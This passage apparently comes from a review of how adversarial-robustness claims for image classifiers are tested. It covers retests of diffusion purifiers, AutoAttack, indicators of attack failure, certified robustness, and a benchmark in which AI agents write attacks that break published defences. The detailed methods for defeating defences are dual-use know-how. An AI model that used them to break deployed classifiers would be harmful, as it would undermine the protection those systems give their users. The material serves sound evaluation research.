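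These counts do not give a failure rate for all defences. Researchers tend to attack defences that seem breakable, and a failed attempt is hard to publish. Even a successful attack on one defence often isn't enough for a paper. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, note that published attack papers tend to break many defences at once.

The ICLR study is the least affected, because Athalye and colleagues tested every defence that met their criteria, but there were only nine. Even if these were a random sample of all such defences, seven failures in nine would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. All nine also came from one conference in one year, when designers were only beginning to use iterative attacks as standard.

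Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences for variety and did not drop any after seeing the results. But they took only one defence for each idea, which favours unusual mechanisms over the many small variations on adversarial training, the defences most likely to keep their accuracy. A random sample of published defences would probably include more models that lose a few points of accuracy and fewer that fall to zero.

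Which kinds of defence failed is more informative than how many failed. Separate studies, using different attacks, repeatedly broke defences based on filters, random components, detectors and ensembles. A new defence of one of these kinds therefore deserves much more suspicion than a new form of adversarial training.

### Diffusion-based purification

The most prominent recent example is diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean images before classification. Its appeal is that it needs no adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the originally reported robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known version, as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That would have put it close to the best adversarially trained models.

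Testing a defence like DiffPure is difficult because the generator runs dozens of times on each image. Computing the gradient in the usual way requires storing every intermediate result, which can exceed a computer's memory. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards in time, but numerical errors can make the resulting gradient inaccurate.

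Designers of other purifiers computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This shortcut works against JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean images, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient for them.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the purifier with a version that removes the same noise in fewer steps, then computed gradients through that version. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

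| Defence | Earlier method | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, a purifier guided by the input image | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, a purifier without a diffusion model | 47.2% | 0.0% |

AutoAttack is a poor choice for testing DiffPure because it overstates the defence's robustness, even though it had exposed inflated claims for dozens of other models. It left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD did with gradients averaged over the defence's random draws.

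*ADBM* (2024) criticised the retests, arguing that Lee and Kim's shortened purifier gives only an approximate gradient and that another group, which had computed the full gradient, used too few iterations or too few random samples.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in all the earlier code for computing full gradients. In some programs, rounding made the purifier run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward calculations. Others left out some of the ways the input affects the result. For example, GDMP repeatedly compares the image it is cleaning with the original input, and the earlier code left the effect of this comparison out of the gradient.

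### Counting failures in a random defence

With a purifier in place, the same adversarial image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image only once understates the risk from an attacker who can submit it again.

Suppose every adversarial image fools the classifier on 15% of attempts. A test with one attempt per image would measure 85% accuracy, but an attacker who submits an image ten times has an 80% chance of at least one success. If the defence purifies the image many times and takes a majority vote, it will almost always classify it correctly.

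Kassis and colleagues tested both rules on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using corrected gradients and ten purified copies of each image.

| Defence | Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Any error in ten counts | 89.1% | 17.2% | 81% |
| DiffPure | Majority vote | 91.0% | 39.5% | 57% |
| GDMP | Any error in ten counts | 91.8% | 7.0% | 92% |
| GDMP | Majority vote | 92.2% | 16.8% | 82% |

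The stricter rule barely lowers clean accuracy, so the lower scores under attack aren't simply a result of the defences' randomness. But the rule accounts for much of the apparent progress since 2023. With one purification per image and ten iterations, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.1% robust accuracy for DiffPure, no lower than the 46.8% Lee and Kim measured with 200 iterations. The corrected gradients also matter, since a similar attack run with DiffHammer's code had left DiffPure with 36.9% under the any-error rule, more than twice the new figure.

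These tests used only 256 images, so the 39.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between that result and the original claim. On ImageNet at 4/255, the same two purifiers kept 30% to 33% accuracy with a majority vote of eight.

MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier with a reported accuracy of 92.67%, had the largest drop. It builds a new image from pure noise, and the input affects the classifier only by guiding this process. The original test had not computed gradients through that guidance. When these gradients were included, accuracy under majority vote fell to 25.8%. Kassis and colleagues call this worse than the older purifiers, but it is worse only than DiffPure and better than GDMP's 16.8% in the table, though the number of purified copies differed.

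The remaining robustness seems to come mostly from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random values and concluded that purifiers avoid attacks mainly through random variation and do little to remove the perturbation.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.1%, even with majority voting. But the attack limits an estimate of visible difference rather than the L∞ norm, so these figures don't measure accuracy at 8/255.

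In response, *TARO* (2026) presents a purifier that stays substantially more robust against this smooth attack than standard purifiers, which fall to 0%. Its designers ran that test themselves, as DiffPure's did at first, so the result needs an independent retest before anyone relies on it.

### A gain with a different cause

A retest can also confirm a gain but show that it has a different cause. Several studies have reported that networks with a small quantum circuit resist attacks better than ordinary ones. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined one such network, which also adds random noise to its input. L∞ attacks with default settings succeeded less often against it than against a matching ordinary network in 94 of 96 comparisons.

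They then built 30 adaptive attacks and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. The advantage shrank to between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points of robust accuracy on average. An ordinary network trained with the same input noise did just as well, so the quantum circuit added no measurable robustness. The attacks alone would not have revealed this, because the remaining gain was real.

### Re-evaluation by AI agents

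Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Two of them later helped build AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents can devise these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST), and must return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images.

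Carlini and colleagues began with over 600,000 research papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. They could run only 46 of these papers' defences, which gave 51 "real-world" implementations. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Another 24 implementations came from a self-study course that rewrites known defences in short, clear code. The selection depends on whether old code still works, not on whether a defence looks weak, though it deliberately includes few versions of adversarial training.

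The table combines results from the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* and the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). All the named models are Anthropic language models.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

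Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty lies in the code. In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. None of the agents in that study broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

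The agents also had trouble with obfuscated gradients, a problem that human evaluators have specialised in. When a defence's obfuscated gradients pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right fix, and giving them the published paper describing the attack that broke the defence did not help much. This makes it unlikely that the agents' successes came from remembering known attacks.

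The 37% doesn't measure how many published defences are weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the original is broken. A failed attack doesn't show that a defence works either. Even a perfect attacker wouldn't score 100%, because a robust model can keep more than half its accuracy under attack, as the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues narrowly does at a perturbation size of 8/255.

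These results date from 2025, and current agents are much better at long programming tasks, so they could probably break more defences. The first version's attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford to have an agent attack a defence before publishing it.

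## What makes a low success rate believable

An attack can have a low success rate because few adversarial examples exist within ε or because it failed to find the ones that do. A paper's own results often show which explanation is right, since a working attack produces predictable patterns. Athalye and colleagues describe several departures from these patterns that suggest masked gradients.

### Checks on a set of results

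A many-step attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack such as FGSM with the same ε, because it can correct its direction along the way. If FGSM does better, the many-step attack has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss.

White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack too. If the black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. A failed black-box attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, especially if the attack relies on transfer. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

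A low success rate is hard to believe if random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest checking for this by trying 100,000 or more random points within ε. Random search is a very weak attack, so if it succeeds, the gradient-based attack should have succeeded too. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

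An attack's success rate should rise with ε and reach 100% when ε is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. Tramèr and colleagues retested an MNIST classifier whose designers had failed to reduce its accuracy to zero even at an ε of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy below 50% by trying a few thousand random perturbations, which worked mainly because the classifier was itself random and its scores varied so much between runs.

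More iterations and restarts should eventually stop changing the result. If accuracy is still falling at the strongest setting, a longer attack would lower it further. However, a broken attack can also pass this check. For example, if the gradient is zero, the result is the same after 10 iterations as after 10,000.

A failed check means the attack has a problem, but the defence may still be good. On the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 90.57% robust accuracy with Auto-PGD and 88.56% with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The gradient-based attack had missed some adversarial examples, but most of the claimed robustness was real.

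### Finding two faults in a results table

Suppose a paper claims 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and supports the claim with these invented results.

| Test | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 90% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 64% |
| PGD, 20 iterations | 8/255 | 58% |
| PGD, 200 iterations, 10 starts | 8/255 | 57% |
| Random noise, 100,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 86% |
| Examples transferred from an undefended network | 8/255 | 41% |
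| PGD, 20 iterations | 4/255 | 72% |
| PGD, 20 iterations | 16/255 | 39% |
| PGD, 20 iterations | 128/255 | 22% |

Most of the table looks sound. PGD beats FGSM, extra iterations and restarts barely change the results, random noise has little effect, and accuracy falls as ε grows.

The first fault is that transferred examples reduce accuracy to 41%, while white-box PGD reduces it only to 57%. The second is that accuracy is still 22% at a perturbation size of 128/255. An attacker can turn every image plain grey at that size, which should leave accuracy no higher than about 10%, so PGD is getting stuck even though adversarial examples are plentiful.

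The reader can also correct the 37% success rate that the claim implies. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 41%, so the true success rate is at least (90 − 41)/90, or 54%. It is probably higher, because transfer is a weak form of attack.

### Why a curve says more than one point

A paper that tested only 8/255 would miss the second fault. Testing at sizes above the claimed one checks whether the attack works and shows how quickly protection falls as the perturbation grows. Results at smaller sizes show how many images lie close to the decision boundary.

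Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested an undefended MNIST network at several sizes.

| ε, 0 to 1 | Accuracy after FGSM | Accuracy after PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The two attacks are 28 points apart at an ε of 0.15, but they would look equally strong if tested only at 0.02 or only at 0.30. The true gap at 0.15 may be wider, because PGD took only 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. A pixel value that started at one limit couldn't reach the other.

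*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows most of this advice. On CIFAR-10, it tests an addition to adversarial training against PGD with 1 to 200 iterations, 20-iteration PGD at ε from 2/255 to 64/255, and AutoAttack. Accuracy fell as ε grew, both with and without the addition.

### What an FGSM result can support

Some recent evaluations still rely on FGSM. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked AI agents to audit models that make predictions from tables of patient data. Each audit gives a score out of 100, with 35 points for resistance to FGSM.

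Some of the models consist of decision trees, which have no usable gradient. The audit therefore computes gradients on a stand-in logistic regression and applies the perturbations to the real models. It then measures the fall in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

For a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data, AUROC fell by 0.996, so the attacked model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which is solid evidence of weakness. A tree-based model trained on FGSM examples lost no AUROC and received all 35 points. Eniolade acknowledges that this model may be robust, or that the stand-in's gradients may have been little better than noise.

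The model scored 90.41 in total, above the 80 needed for the verdict "production". Without the FGSM points it would score 55.41, and the verdict would be "not recommended". A low FGSM success rate is not enough evidence to justify that difference unless a many-step attack confirms it.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

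1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once for 100 iterations and accepts any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss runs for 100 iterations against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current image and steps towards it. It tries nine targets, with 100 iterations each.
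4. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps the changes that help. It sees the model's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein chose such different attacks because each can fail badly on its own. On the model where it did worst, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the targeted DLR version of Auto-PGD.

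On a model defended with k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40% and 32%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20%, a clear sign of gradient masking. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, but this still overestimated the model's robustness. With twice as many queries and ten starts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8% on a sample of 500 images.

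Defences that use randomness also need a different version of AutoAttack. The adversarial examples that FAB finds lie so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness in the model can make them fail, so Croce and Hein leave FAB out. They also average 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

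Some papers use fewer attacks or images than the full evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the test set. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points above the RobustBench figures, within the margin of error of about 2 points for a sample that size. Comparisons within the paper are safer, because every model is tested on the same images. Leaving out FAB often makes little difference, but FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on five of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested.

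### Indicators of attack failure

The checks on a results table use only final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for faults while the attack runs, and it defines six warnings with a suggested fix for each.

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty part |
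| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
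| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

For example, if the loss has improved by 1.50 in total and 0.03 of that came in the last ten iterations, those iterations account for 2% of the improvement and the attack should run for longer.

Silent success is purely a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. In the original test of k-WTA, it affected 23% of the images.

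They applied the indicators to seven defences, mostly ones whose original tests were known to be wrong, using 100 images each.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy after fixes | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients |
| k-WTA | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation |
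| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep Neural Rejection, another detector | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation |

Attacks reduced the accuracy of an undefended network to 0% and that of an adversarially trained one to 48%, and neither result set off any warnings. The repaired attack on k-WTA still set off warnings. These warnings were correct because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of k-WTA networks to almost zero.

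The unconstrained test is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on ε against six newer defences, five of them from RobustBench. It failed on two to five of ten images for each of the RobustBench models and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which is probably too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. One of the six, the 2019 WideResNet-28-10, had 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020, and RobustBench still listed the same figure in 2026.

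A test that raises no warnings doesn't prove robustness. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Whether an attack's path predicts robustness

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* examines whether the path PGD takes can reveal how robust a model is. It uses three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One is undefended, and the other two were adversarially trained, one at an ε of 0.1 and the other at 0.2.

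The study measured robust accuracy with 20-iteration PGD and three restarts. For single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, it then recorded the loss, the iteration at which the label first changed, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Gradient similarity at first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
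| Undefended | 91.6% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.20 |

The two trained networks had similar loss curves, with final losses 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.2 differed by 60 points. The study concludes that the shape of the path doesn't measure robustness. This comparison is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust and similar curves would be expected.

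The gradient similarities support the conclusion better. They differed greatly at 0.1 even though robust accuracy was almost the same, so a smooth path does not reliably indicate either strength or weakness.

The study finds the iteration of first failure the most informative measure. But an image that survives all 20 iterations counts towards robust accuracy, so this measure partly repeats the result it is meant to predict. With one dataset and one small architecture, the experiment gives no reason to replace success rates with measures of the path.

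### Why a new defence needs its own attack

Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. Its designers should therefore ask why standard attacks might fail and build an attack that avoids the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence. Another common mistake is to choose a loss that doesn't match the attack's goal, so even a perfect optimiser might not produce a wrong label.

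For example, Tramèr and colleagues broke a detector that checks how much an image's logits change when it adds noise. Attacks that minimise distance produce images that are unusually sensitive to noise, while PGD produces unusually confident predictions, so the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues made the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, so it looked normal to the detector.

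The same problem affects a simple filter, tested by Hummel and colleagues, that reduces images to 16 brightness levels. The filter raised accuracy on PGD images at an ε of 0.15 from 32.5% to 46.6%. The gain was between 14.1 and 14.6 points over five random starts, so it wasn't due to chance. But PGD had attacked the network without the filter, and an attack on both together might remove the gain. Hummel and colleagues present the filter only as an illustration.

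### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label the model gives an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each part of a network can take. Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so its perturbed value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes u = 2x and another computes v = x. The label stays the same as long as u − v − 0.3 is positive.

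The range for u is 0.8 to 1.2 and for v is 0.4 to 0.6. The worst combination gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the image. Yet the image is safe, because u − v − 0.3 equals x − 0.3, which is never below 0.1. The method fails because it lets u and v take their worst values at the same time, although both depend on x. At an ε of 0.05, the worst combination gives 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.05, so the method can certify the image.

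Randomised smoothing certifies predictions under the L2 norm. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, no perturbation shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.58, which on a CIFAR-10 image covers every L∞ change of up to about 2.7/255. Because p must be estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability.

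Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 images, an attack breaks 400 of them and a certificate covers another 450. The remaining 150 are undecided, so the true success rate is between 40% and 55%. If a stronger attack breaks 60 of the undecided images and a better certificate covers another 50, the true rate is between 46% and 50%.

One certifiable MNIST network had a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack at an ε of 0.3. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the certified accuracy was 93.32%. Only 0.64% of the test images had withstood AutoAttack without being certified, so the true success rate was between 4.5% and 5.1%. At the smaller ε of 0.1, Wong and colleagues certified about 97% of MNIST images.

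Certified rates have been lower on photographs. In 2019, Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to be certifiable against perturbations of 2/255. It classified only 66.3% of clean images correctly, which is an upper limit on its certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network in the same study classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences couldn't yet match adversarial training at large ε on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

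A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verification programs. Certified images are therefore worth attacking too, because a single success within the certified limit proves that the certificate is wrong.
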